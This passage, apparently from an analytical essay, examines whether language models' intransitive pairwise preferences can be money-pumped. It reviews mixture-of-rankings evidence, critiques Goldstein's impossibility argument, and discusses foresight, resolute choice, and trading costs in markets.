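| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (4.1) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 1.0 (3.1) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 1.0 (7.7) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) |
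| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 4.5 (5.5) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 3.0* (not reported) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.02) |

Most combinations needed several components, as the theory predicts. But in eight of the 28, one component was enough, even though the test had rejected a single ordering for each. A single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it can't produce the excess. The clearest case is OLMo 3 on half-lives, which needed only one component but had the fifth-largest excess in the table. Across all the combinations with both figures, the correlation between the number of components and the excess is only about 0.3.

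A few competing rankings therefore cannot explain all of the intransitivity. One possible cause of the rest is a bias toward some of the letters used to label the options. Each pair apparently kept the same letters throughout, and no small set of rankings could reproduce the pattern this bias would create. Another possible cause is that the models' scores really depend on which two options they compare.

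The mixture's predictions are better evidence for it. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most combinations, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. On jokes and populations the gains were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one component on those lists, but their own counts for populations reach 4.9.

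The components are sometimes easy to interpret. In the mixture fitted to people's answers about the runaway car, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured saving doctors and executives over them. Averaging these two moral views would hide a real disagreement. Gemma 4 had a single component, which resembled the larger human one (correlation 0.68).

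On factual questions, the components look more like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its dominant component. Confusion about one item doesn't have to create a cycle. Suppose a model ranks Denver near the top in 40% of its answers and near the bottom in the rest, and ranks every other city correctly. The tenth-largest city then beats the thirtieth every time, and each of them beats Denver 60% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but strong stochastic transitivity would require the tenth-largest city to beat Denver 100% of the time, 40 points more than it does.

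Some of the counts are also uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the fitting method worked well for up to four components but less well for five, so counts near the maximum of five are rough. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects several options together, and that they have no independent evidence that the components exist inside the models. They fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four wordings, so a component could reflect only how a model responds to one wording.

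### Goldstein's impossibility argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein makes the much stronger claim that the architecture of language models guarantees intransitive preferences. His argument concerns questions asked in separate contexts, and he accepts that a model could stay consistent within a single conversation.

He starts from the fact that a next-word predictor spreads its probability over several possible continuations. He also assumes that an ideally rational model would be semantically coherent, meaning that its answers to related questions reflect one view of what the questions mean. If it gives "yes" a 70% probability when asked whether a claim is true, for instance, it gives "no" a 70% probability when asked whether the claim is false. Applied to choices, this means that the probabilities for every pair come from a single distribution over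 complete rankings. He gives an example with four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Weight | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under greedy selection, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time. This is Condorcet's paradox, with rankings in place of voters. (Goldstein writes that rankings with A above B have 0.8 of the weight, but the table gives 0.6. The error doesn't affect the result.)

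He makes a parallel argument about belief. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three hypotheses about their chances. The hypotheses put the chance of A at 30%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of B at 40%, 20% and 10%, so the chance of "A or B" is 70%, 30% and 30%. If the model always gives its likeliest answer, it will answer 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses agree on that last figure. If it trades bets that pay $100 at those prices, buying the first two and selling the third, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who averaged the hypotheses by weight would answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

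The table of rankings proves that a semantically coherent model can have cyclic preferences. But a cycle is not guaranteed, even for a model that gives some probability to every possible ranking. Goldstein is therefore wrong to claim that a cycle must occur once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings.

One counterexample is the Plackett–Luce distribution, which builds a ranking from the top, choosing each successive option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or 33%, and even the reverse ranking has a probability of 7%. A ranks above B 60% of the time, B above C 67% of the time, and A above C 75% of the time, so the majorities are transitive. This holds for any number of options, because the chance that one option ranks above another is its weight divided by the sum of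 the two weights, which gives the majority to the option with the larger weight. Softmax choice with fixed scores is also a counterexample, because adding a Gumbel shock to each option's score and ranking the totals produces exactly this distribution.

Majorities also cannot cycle when rankings follow a Mallows distribution. This distribution has a central ranking, and a ranking's probability is multiplied by a constant below 1 for each pair it puts in the opposite order from the centre. If the central ranking is A, B, C and the constant is one half, A ranks above B 67% of the time, B above C 67%, and A above C 76%. The majorities always follow the central ranking because, if the centre has A above B, swapping the two in any ranking that has B above A gives a ranking closer to the centre, and therefore more probable.

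Majorities are also transitive when rankings are single-peaked, a condition Gordienko and colleagues discuss. The options lie along a line, and each ranking has one best point, with options getting worse the further they are from it on either side. Suppose a model is unsure which room temperature is ideal but always prefers settings closer to the ideal. It may rank 18, 20 and 22 degrees in several ways, but it never puts 20 last, so its majority choices can't cycle. In Goldstein's example, by contrast, each of the three options comes last in at least one ranking.

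Such structure is fairly common. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics in the benchmark data, and in 1,426 of them the metrics' rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects. Even when rankings are not single-peaked, cycles are not especially likely. If every way of dividing probability among the six rankings of three options is equally likely, only one in 16 produces a cycle. The risk grows with the number of options, so the argument makes it plausible that a model with loosely structured preferences over a long list has some cycles. Goldstein concedes that much depends on whether the rankings largely agree.

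His claim about sampling is also wrong. He argues that if a model samples its answers, two rankings are enough to break transitivity, because the model can use one ranking for some pairs and the other for the rest. That works for A, B, C and its reverse. If each has a weight of 50%, taking one sampled answer per pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time. But if the rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, the model always picks A over B and A over C, so its answers can vary only on B and C and can't form a cycle. Even where sampled answers do cycle, this may be noise around transitive majorities.

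Real models are also not semantically coherent. Two prompts that differ only in the order of the options mean the same thing, but models answer them differently because of position bias. Goldstein cites another failure, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that "A is B" can't answer a question that requires "B is A". He notes that the curse was less severe in GPT-4 than in GPT-3 and treats coherence as an ideal that better models approach. His argument can't show whether preferences cycle in a model that falls short of this ideal.

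A defender of language models might reply that a model has coherent internal preferences that its answers fail to express. Goldstein responds that such internal states wouldn't play the role of beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with desires to determine how attractive each action is, whereas a language model produces a text because it is a probable continuation. He adds that the resulting actions would still be incoherent. This last point depends on the guarantee, so it fails along with the guarantee.

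The first point doesn't account for the fact that a token's score can track the value of an option. In the models that Buchanan and Foster could inspect, the value formula for portfolios explained most of the variation in the score gaps. Goldstein objects that probability and value have different structures, since the probability of "A or B" is a sum and its expected value is an average. But choosing between A and B requires only that the better option get the higher score. In a footnote, he mentions choosers of this kind, which select actions with probability proportional to exponentiated value, but he leaves them for future work.

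He also considers two ways a model could avoid cycles by altering its token probabilities. It could give up semantic coherence, answering the questions about A and B and about B and C as usual, then adjusting its answer about A and C to fit. He replies that training rewards predicting human text, and this would make the model worse at it. The model could also become certain of one ranking, but he argues that training penalises extreme predictions. Both replies are about learning to predict text, and he sets aside the later training in which developers reward preferred answers. Neither change is needed to avoid cycles, because a softmax chooser with fixed scores is semantically coherent, remains uncertain about every pair, and still has transitive majorities.

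## Whether a model with cyclic preferences would accept every trade

Even if a model's preferences form a lasting cycle and it has money and goods to trade, a trader can exploit it only if it accepts one offer after another. It might refuse because the price is too high, because it can predict that the trades will return it to its original item with less money, or because it has a record of what it held at the start.

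### The price of a swap

Someone who prefers phone C to phone A may not be willing to pay a dollar to swap A for C. Suppose the phone shopper would pay up to $20 to swap A for C, up to $5 to swap C for B, and up to 40 cents to swap B for A. A trader who charges a dollar per swap makes two sales, but she then keeps phone B because returning to A is worth less than a dollar to her. To complete the circuit, he must charge no more than 40 cents for the last swap. If he prices each swap separately, he can earn almost $25.40 per circuit, but he can repeat this only if the amounts she is willing to pay don't fall as she gets poorer.

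Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of such arguments, assumes that there is always a payment small enough for the agent to accept the trade. In his view, rationality requires anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another to prefer it by some margin. A forum post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, argues instead that payments do not come in arbitrarily small sizes, so an agent could prefer A to B and still refuse to give up B for A at any price a trader can charge.

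The trader could respond by asking the agent to pay a dollar only with some small probability p, and lowering p until the agent accepted. According to the post, though, the trader would need a physical way to produce an event with that probability. Each extra coin flip only halves the chance, so some probabilities would take more flips than anyone could perform. One reader suggested that the odds of a cheap lottery ticket, about one in a billion, would be low enough in practice. But what counts as low enough depends only on the agent's preferences, and the agent might refuse any risk of paying.

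The post is right that a cycle does not guarantee the trader a profit. It also concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the three options, although it would willingly go round the cycle for free. Little money is at stake. An agent that accepted a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a dollar on every swap would lose an average of 0.3 cents over a million circuits.

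A language model encounters a price as more words in the prompt. Suppose each dollar of the price takes k points off the lead in token score that the new option would otherwise have. The model then accepts more than half the time if the price is below the lead divided by k. Around a loop of three, the most a trader can charge is

(lead of A over B + lead of B over C + lead of C over A) / k.

With fixed scores these leads add up to zero, so no set of prices earns a profit. If each lead is instead 0.2 and k is 0.05, the trader can charge up to $4 per swap, or $12 per circuit. But if mentioning any fee, however small, takes half a point off the lead, the model will usually refuse to pay even though its free choices cycle. A researcher can't tell from the free choices whether a fee has this effect. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* suggests that a model's prices need not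 follow its choices.

When a model's choices are sampled, a trader can take money from it even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the trader charges $1 per swap and repeats any offer the model refuses. At a temperature of 1, the model with leads of 0.2 accepts 54% of offers and loses about $54 per 100 offers. A model that gives all three options the same fixed score, and is equally sensitive to price, accepts 49% and loses about $49. The cycle therefore accounts for only about $5 of the first model's losses. Under greedy selection, the first model would accept all 100 offers and the second would accept none.

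### Looking ahead

In the original story, the shopper is what Gustafsson calls a myopic chooser, someone who judges each offer as if it were the only one. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that she could foresee the later offers and refuse to trade. If she loses money only because the trader knows his plan and she doesn't, the cause may be her ignorance rather than her preferences.

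Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), makes the objection precise with backward induction, working out the last choice first. Suppose now that every swap around the loop is worth more than a dollar to the shopper. She knows the trader will offer C, then B, then A, for a dollar each, and will leave as soon as she refuses.

1. At the third offer, she would own B and have spent two dollars. She would pay a third dollar for A.
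2. At the second offer, she would own C and have spent one dollar. Accepting B would lead to A with three dollars gone, and she prefers C with one dollar gone. She would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore gets her C for one dollar, which she prefers to keeping A. She accepts.

She buys one phone that she wanted, and the pump stops.

Rabinowicz then shows how a more persistent trader can restart it. The trader again makes three offers, but whenever she refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage. Her final position depends only on how many offers she accepts.

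| Offers accepted | Phone she ends up with | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | $0 |
| One | C | $1 |
| Two | B | $2 |
| Three | A | $3 |

She prefers each row to the one above it, so she will accept the last offer whatever she has done before. Because she knows this, she expects accepting the second offer to move her final position down one row, and she will accept it too. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. She ends up with A and three dollars less, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

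The weak point in this reasoning is that, to judge the first offer, the shopper has to predict what she would do after refusing it. By her own reasoning, refusing would be a mistake, and someone who has just made a mistake has less reason to trust herself to choose well afterwards. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) tried to remove the need for that trust. Rabinowicz had also tried to avoid it with another decision problem, in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*.

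Gustafsson's version is the Upfront Money Pump. The shopper owns A, and the trader first offers to leave her alone for a small payment. If she refuses, he offers her B for A at no charge. If she refuses again, he offers her C for A. He leaves as soon as she accepts anything. She would take C at the last offer, so at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between A minus the payment and B. She pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing everything.

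The argument doesn't rely on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose it would be reasonable to refuse the first two offers, first refusing to pay and then refusing B. She would then still trust herself at the third offer and expect to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. At least one of the two refusals must therefore be a mistake. Now suppose refusing to pay is not a mistake. Then refusing B is, and she can expect to take B at the second offer. But she prefers A minus the payment to B, so refusing to pay would be a mistake after all.

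Foresight still limits how much a victim can lose. In the Upfront Money Pump, the victim can lose no more than she would pay to have A instead of B. A shopper with the unequal limits of $20, $5 and 40 cents can therefore lose at most 40 cents, compared with almost $25.40 per circuit if she were myopic. Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers that would cost the victim over a million dollars, but it works only if adding the same small sum to every option leaves her preferences unchanged.

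The trader must also convince the agent that he will carry out his plan. A model may have only his text as evidence. If the later offers seem unlikely, it has less reason to pay him to leave.

### Sticking to a plan

Another defence is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed as an alternative to backward induction. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and follows it. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute shopper decides to keep A, then refuses to pay, refuses B and finally refuses C, so she keeps her phone and her money.

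Gustafsson argues that this is not a rational way to save cyclic preferences. If the shopper still prefers C at the last offer, she is choosing against her own preference. If the plan has changed her preference, she has avoided the pump only by giving up the cycle, which supports the argument that the cycle was irrational. If the plan makes her unable to accept, she has used a form of self-control that the original problem did not include. If she refuses because she hates being pumped, she is giving weight to an opportunity she has already lost or can't rationally expect to use.

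These objections may show that the resolute shopper is irrational, but they don't help the trader, who still can't get her to pay. Rabinowicz regards resolution as a useful ability that people have to different degrees, but he denies that rationality requires it.

Resolution also requires a plan worth choosing. When the shopper considers all three phones together, each loses to another, so she may find none acceptable. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a justified choice from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. A model told to name one of three options will usually do so, and that gives it a plan whether or not the choice is justified.

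For a model, following a plan differs little from changing a preference. Once "keep A" is in its context, it affects how the model scores later answers. If the model then usually keeps A, it prefers A in that context, though its answers in fresh contexts may still cycle. Gustafsson's objection to changing preferences applies here, but a trader confined to that conversation has no cycle to exploit.

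### One conversation or many

For his money pump, Goldstein asks a model in separate contexts whether it would pay a small price to have A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. This design makes the model myopic, because each prompt contains only one offer.

He concludes that a model with his four weighted rankings would answer yes to all three questions if its answers follow those rankings. But the price can easily change the result. When a swap is free, rankings with 60% of the weight favour it. If the price reverses the preference in rankings with more than 10% of the total weight, support falls below half and the most likely answer becomes no. The wording matters too, because a model that tends to agree with whatever a user suggests might say yes to all three questions without having cyclic preferences.

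In a single conversation, a model that has chosen A over B and B over C can read those answers and choose A over C, even if it would have picked C in a fresh context. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice. He also distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to hold the same preferences across all conversations, from the agent of the context, whose preferences form within a single conversation.

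A model that can see the history may not use it. Memory alone may not prevent exploitation either, although the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the assumption in its title. At the last offer of the original pump, the shopper may remember that she started with A and has spent two dollars. But refusing won't get the money back, and she still prefers paying a third dollar for A to keeping B. Memory helps if it changes her preferences, or if she can use the first circuit to predict the next one.

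The ranking a model keeps to within a conversation can also depend on which question comes first. Suppose a model owns A, and in fresh contexts it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader asks it to compare B with C and then C with A. It picks B and then C, so to stay consistent it must rank B above A. The trader sells it B for A and a dollar. He then opens a new conversation and offers A for B and a dollar. With no earlier answers to match, the model prefers A and accepts. After two swaps instead of three, it has A again and two dollars less, although it was consistent within each conversation.

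Rabinowicz describes the same kind of loss in a married couple with shared property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. Charging for each trade, a trader gives the wife B for A, the husband C for B, and then the wife A for C. The couple has paid three times to get back to A, yet neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and both may know what is happening. Similarly, when several conversations draw on one account, the account can lose money if the model follows one transitive ranking in some of them and a different one in others, even if no single conversation contains a cycle.

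None of the studies of cycles described so far offered a model a series of paid swaps, so they don't show how often a model would pay to trade all the way round a cycle. An experiment could start with triads on which a model reliably cycles in fresh contexts, and give the model one of the three options and a budget. It could then compare three conditions: a new context for each offer, a single conversation, and a single conversation in which the trader announces all the offers beforehand. If losses fell when the model could see its earlier trades, the likely reason would be memory, and any further fall when it also knew the coming offers would likely be due to foresight.

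Such an experiment would need two controls. Repeating the trades on triads where the model's preferences are transitive would measure how much it loses through randomness in sampling alone. Charging the model to swap an option for an identical one would reveal whether it agrees to almost anything.

### What a successful pump would show

Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences rests on two main principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. Under the second principle, it does not matter how likely the agent is to meet a trader who would exploit its preferences, because Gustafsson thinks being rational should not depend on luck.

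Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but not that this alone makes them irrational. Such preferences can also have good grounds. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward describes Johanna Thoma's example of three flats. Flat A has 40 square metres, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. Flat B has 70 square metres, a beautiful view and a 60-minute commute. Flat C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. Thoma prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. Fixed weights on size, view and commute would rule out the cycle, as fixed weights would in a judge model's ratings, so the example is persuasive only if the weights may reasonably change from pair to pair.

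Rabinowicz also offers an analogy with belief. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into excessive doubt has good reason to distrust her future opinions. Yet a persistent bookmaker can exploit the difference between her present and future opinions with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss, even if she foresees all the bets. He concedes that one can resist the comparison, because a person with cyclic preferences does not expect her judgment to get worse. The analogy shows that exploitable attitudes can be rational, but not that cyclic preferences are.

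Others object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers could make even someone with transitive preferences lose money. Suppose a trader pays a growing bonus for each acceptance but takes everything back, plus a fee, from anyone who never stops. Each acceptance looks profitable, but accepting forever leads to a loss. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee the loss at the start and refuse the first offer.

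By these arguments, when a model loses money across separate contexts, its loss is like the couple's and may reflect poor coordination between answers that are each reasonable. There is stronger evidence of a defect in the model's preferences or reasoning if it knows all the coming offers, can see its earlier trades and still pays to return to its starting point.

### Whether capable systems must avoid exploitation

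Some writers on AI safety expect advanced systems to drop cyclic preferences because exploitation would leave them worse off. According to this coherence argument, capable systems will avoid exploitation, which requires them to maximise expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent that does this can't have cyclic preferences. Goldstein names the philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley as critics of this argument, and Bales concludes that the inference fails.

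An agent can avoid a money pump without having coherent preferences, which is one gap in the argument. If the agent refused to buy back anything it had sold, the original pump would stop after two swaps, but its pairwise preferences could remain as cyclic as before. Removing the cycles would not protect an agent from every pump either. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, agents who avoid bets with unknown odds are also open to money pumps.

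Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which leave them with one option when they could have had another that they strictly prefer. He mainly has in mind agents that can't rank some pairs of options, but he suspects that the same holds for agents with intransitive preferences. He argues that an agent can avoid the loss if it knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Otherwise, the loss may be due to ignorance or poor reasoning rather than a defect in its preferences.

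The persistent trader and the Upfront Money Pump are serious problems for the first half of this argument, because they exploit agents with strict cycles even when those agents know the offers and reason backwards. Thornley's argument works better for a milder kind of intransitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C, even when one of them costs a few cents. A trader gives it a free choice between A and C. If it takes C, he sells it B for a cent and then A for another cent, so it has paid two cents for something it could have had for free. An agent that looks ahead takes A immediately to avoid this.

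The same agent would pay one cent to take A at the start, because otherwise it would end up with A anyway and pay two cents. If the trader made no later offers, the agent might well choose C. It is therefore paying to avoid having more options, which some regard as close enough to exploitation to justify keeping transitivity. Thornley is inclined to call the behaviour irrational, but he points out that it is not a dominated strategy, since the agent never ends up with something it considers worse than another available option.

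The second half of his argument is less reassuring for predicting how AI systems will behave. Real systems rarely know every future offer, so they could still lose money through ignorance. Thornley himself now doubts that advanced systems would know every future offer, and he allows that this may be a reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

Defenders of the coherence argument can also set rationality aside and treat money pumps as a security problem. An agent with cyclic preferences will have trouble keeping its resources in a hostile environment. It may waste them even when no one is trading with it. If it would always leave apples for bananas, bananas for carrots, and carrots for apples, it could spend its life walking from one to the next in a room with all three. Goldstein suggests that people might use this weakness to drain resources from AI systems that had turned against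 them.

The security argument depends on how often such losses occur and whether anything corrects the system afterwards. Gustafsson's book doesn't provide that evidence, because he explicitly does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. Evolution in hostile environments may have made humans more coherent. Training would put similar pressure on a model only if cyclic choices lowered its reward, and a model loses nothing through such choices if it answers each comparison in a fresh context and has no assets.

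## Costless exchange: what markets supply and text does not

The phone shopper can lose three dollars because she owns a phone, has money to spend and trades in a working market. A language model that compares two texts has no phone and no money, so its cycles may cause no one any loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites research by Chadwick and colleagues that describes models' intransitive preferences as directly exploitable through money pumps. That can be true only if something outside the model supplies goods, money and a way to trade them.

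### What the trader takes from the market

The money pump relies on five features of ordinary trade:

- People own goods and can give them up. The shopper has to hand over phone A to get phone C.
- Both sides use the same currency. The trader can add up his takings because she pays for every swap in dollars.
- Trades are binding. The shopper can't reclaim phone A after thinking it over.
- The trades end where they began. The shopper has phone A again, and the trader has his original stock.
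- Offers cost nothing to make or refuse. The trader can keep asking for as long as he likes.

These conditions are demanding even for people. In the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, readers looked for real victims and found few that fitted. One suggested habitual gamblers, but others replied that gamblers may be paying for excitement, much as people pay to see a film. If so, they got something for their money and don't end where they began. Another reader described a fictional schoolboy who accepts sandwiches that his classmates share with him and sells them back when the classmates get hungry. The classmates first gain the pleasure of sharing and later pay in cash, so the two halves of the exchange are in different units.

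The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* mentions only in passing the condition that offers are free. The agent it describes would keep going round the cycle "if we can ignore the inherent costs of trading".

### Comparing texts is not trading

A judge model that calls answer B better than answer A owns neither answer and gives up nothing when it chooses B. Text is also easy to copy, so even a person who picks B usually still has A. If someone asks a model to compare three drafts and its choices form a cycle, they still have all three drafts afterwards.

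A researcher can add a price by asking whether the model would pay a dollar to have B instead of A. But no money changes hands unless a program is set up to make the payment when the model answers "yes". The answer doesn't bind anyone either, because the user can ignore it or ask again.

A return to the starting position is also hard to define. After three offers in one conversation, the context contains all three, so the model is no longer in its starting state. A trader can restore that state by opening a new conversation, but then any loss has to be recorded outside the conversation, such as in a bank balance.

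Offers, finally, are cheap but not free. Every comparison uses computing time, and someone pays for it whether the model accepts or refuses.

A model's verdict changes what people own only when a person or program acts on it, but a simple program can be enough. Suppose a shop lets a model choose its window sign. Whenever a sign maker emails a new design, a program asks the model to compare it with the current one. If the model prefers the new design, the program orders the sign for $200, and the shop throws the old one away. The sign maker makes a profit of $50 on each order. The model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the shop starts with sign A. The sign maker proposes C, then B, then A. After three orders the shop has sign A again and is $600 poorer.

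The design files are as easy to copy as any other text, but each sign has to be physically made, and there is only one window. The shopper's whole loss went to the trader, but in this pump $450 of the $600 is spent on making signs, and the sign maker keeps only $150.

### Who bears the loss

In the sign shop, the money belongs to the operator, the business that built a service around the model, so the operator bears the loss and the model loses nothing. If a shopping assistant spends its user's money, the user bears the loss unless the operator has promised refunds. The developer that trained the model may even gain, because it charges for each comparison.

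A cycle can also waste money without a trader. Suppose a user keeps asking an assistant to improve an essay, and the essay goes from draft A to C to B and back to A. If each draft takes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, the loop costs six cents. The user pays this if billed by the token, and the seller pays it under a flat subscription. Either way, the user loses time. Developers can also lose money this way when they use a judge model to choose which version of a product to release. They may replace version 1 with version 2, version 2 with version 3, and version 3 with version 1, and pay for the engineering work each time.

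This separation weakens the argument that exploitation will push AI systems towards coherent preferences. A person who keeps losing money has a reason to change her choices, but when a model's choices lose someone else's money, correcting them depends on whether that person notices the loss, traces it to the model and can change the model.

### What a trader earns from each offer

A simple illustration shows how much depends on the cost of an offer. Suppose the trader charges a price e for each swap and spends c on each offer, and repeats any offer that the model refuses. Assume that the model's answers are independent of one another and that the price doesn't affect how often it accepts. (That second assumption is reasonable only for small prices. A model that would pay anything could lose its whole budget on one swap, whatever its preferences.)

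If the model accepts 60% of offers, each swap takes 1/0.6 offers on average, or about 1.67. A three-step cycle therefore takes five offers, and the trader's average profit is

3e − 5c.

Now suppose that the model has no preference between two options and flips a coin each time. A swap takes two offers on average, so going from A to B and back takes four. The trader's average profit is

2e − 4c.

If offers are free, both results are positive, and the trader can profit from noise even if the model has a clear preference. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time will still swap A for B about once in every ten offers, then quickly swap back.

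| How the model responds | Average offers per circuit | Average profit per circuit | Offer cost at which profit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts each step of a three-step cycle 90% of the time | 3.3 | 3e − 3.3c | 0.90e |
| Accepts each step of a three-step cycle 60% of the time | 5 | 3e − 5c | 0.60e |
| Flips a coin between two options | 4 | 2e − 4c | 0.50e |
| Picks A over B 90% of the time | 11.1 | 2e − 11.1c | 0.18e |
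| Always picks A over B | Never completes a circuit | None | None |

A stable cycle matters most when offers are expensive. If an offer costs 55% of the price of a swap, the trader earns 0.25e per circuit from the 60% cycle and loses 0.2e per circuit on the coin-flipper. If an offer costs 1% of the price, he earns 0.59e per offer from the cycle and 0.49e from the coin-flipper, so the cycle adds little.

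The trader's profit also depends on how many times the victim pays. In the standard pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe, the victim pays once to get back to A. That is enough for a philosophical argument, but with 60% acceptance the trader earns only e − 5c per circuit, so he loses money if an offer costs more than a fifth of the price.

The operator also pays to compute the model's answer to each offer. If each answer costs d, a circuit of the 60% cycle costs the operator 3e + 5d, and the 5d is spent even if the model refuses all five offers. Someone who only wants to run up an operator's bill can therefore do it just by asking questions, whatever the model's preferences are.

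### The cost of finding a cycle

The trader also has to find the cycle. With 20 options there are 190 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 190 × 2 × 10 = 3,800 queries.

Suppose each query or offer costs the trader half a cent, so the search costs $19. If he can charge $1 per swap, a 60% cycle earns him about $2.98 per circuit, and he recovers the cost of the search after seven circuits. If he can charge only five cents, he earns 12.5 cents per circuit and needs 152 circuits to recover it.

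Even then, he might have done better not to search. He could swap back and forth between any two options on which the model splits 60 to 40. Two swaps take 1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 4.2, offers on average, so he collects 0.48e per offer, compared with 0.60e for the three-step cycle. At five cents per swap, the cycle earns 0.6 cents more per offer, so it takes almost 3,200 offers to cover the cost of the search.

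The search might also fail. With 20 answers per pair, the majority correctly identifies a 60% preference about 76% of the time, and it identifies all three such preferences in a given cycle only 43% of the time. A model that chose every answer by coin flip would also appear to have about 159 cycles among the 1,140 triads. A trader who followed one of these false cycles would gain nothing from the search, though the model would still accept half of his offers.

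Greedy selection greatly reduces the number of queries the search needs. If the same prompt always gets the same answer, the trader can test every pair of 20 options in both orders with 380 queries, or 190 if he always puts the new option in the same position. He can also stop early. He can arrange the options in a chain in which each beats the next, using at most 69 comparisons, by comparing each option he adds with the middle of the chain so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If any option then beats one earlier in the chain, those two and the options between them form a cycle.

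One contributor to *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* argues that money pumping is therefore a contest of computing power. The exploiter puts effort into finding departures from a consistent ranking, and the victim into avoiding them. The victim may notice the loop after only a few rounds and break it, perhaps creating another in the process. If finding the loop costs more than those rounds bring in, the victim is safe in practice. In the five-cent example, the trader loses money if the victim notices within 151 circuits.

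The contributor leaves open which side has the easier task when the victim is human. A system that keeps a list of its trades seems to have a clear advantage, because it can check whether it has owned something before with a single lookup, while the trader needs dozens or thousands of queries to find a cycle. But unlike people, models have copies with the same parameters, so a cycle found in one copy may work against many. A trader can search on his own account, where the victim can't see him. If the developer has published the parameters, the trader can read the choice probabilities directly instead of sampling. Spread over 1,000 victims, the $19 search costs less than two cents per victim. However, operators give their models different instructions, which might remove or reverse the cycle.

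### Competing traders

The price a trader can charge also depends on having no competitors. Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) gives the example of a consumer who cares half as much about each later day as about today. She wrongly expects that tomorrow she will care equally about that day and the next. She starts with 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. A trader makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer of about 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units, and she accepts because it gives her more on the last day. The next day she wants to consume sooner, so she trades her remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start.

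When several traders compete for her business, they have to offer her better prices. She moves from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the next day back to 3, 2 and 1, so she loses nothing by changing her mind. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general result of this kind for consumers whose satisfaction on each day depends only on that day's consumption. The theorem concerns preferences that change over time, so it doesn't directly cover cycles among goods.

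Trading costs weaken the protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trades are costly, consumers can lose money even in competitive markets, but only if they mispredict their own behaviour. The cycle arithmetic gives a similar result. Competition would push the price of a swap down until 3e equals 5c, leaving traders no profit. The model would still pay 5c per circuit to cover the cost of the offers, and its loss would disappear only if offers were free.

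A user in a private conversation with a model has no competitors, because no one else can make the model an offer. The sign maker is in the same position if the shop accepts designs only from him. If other sign makers could submit the same designs, competition would cut into his $50 profit, but the shop would still pay $450 per circuit for the signs themselves.

### The money pump index

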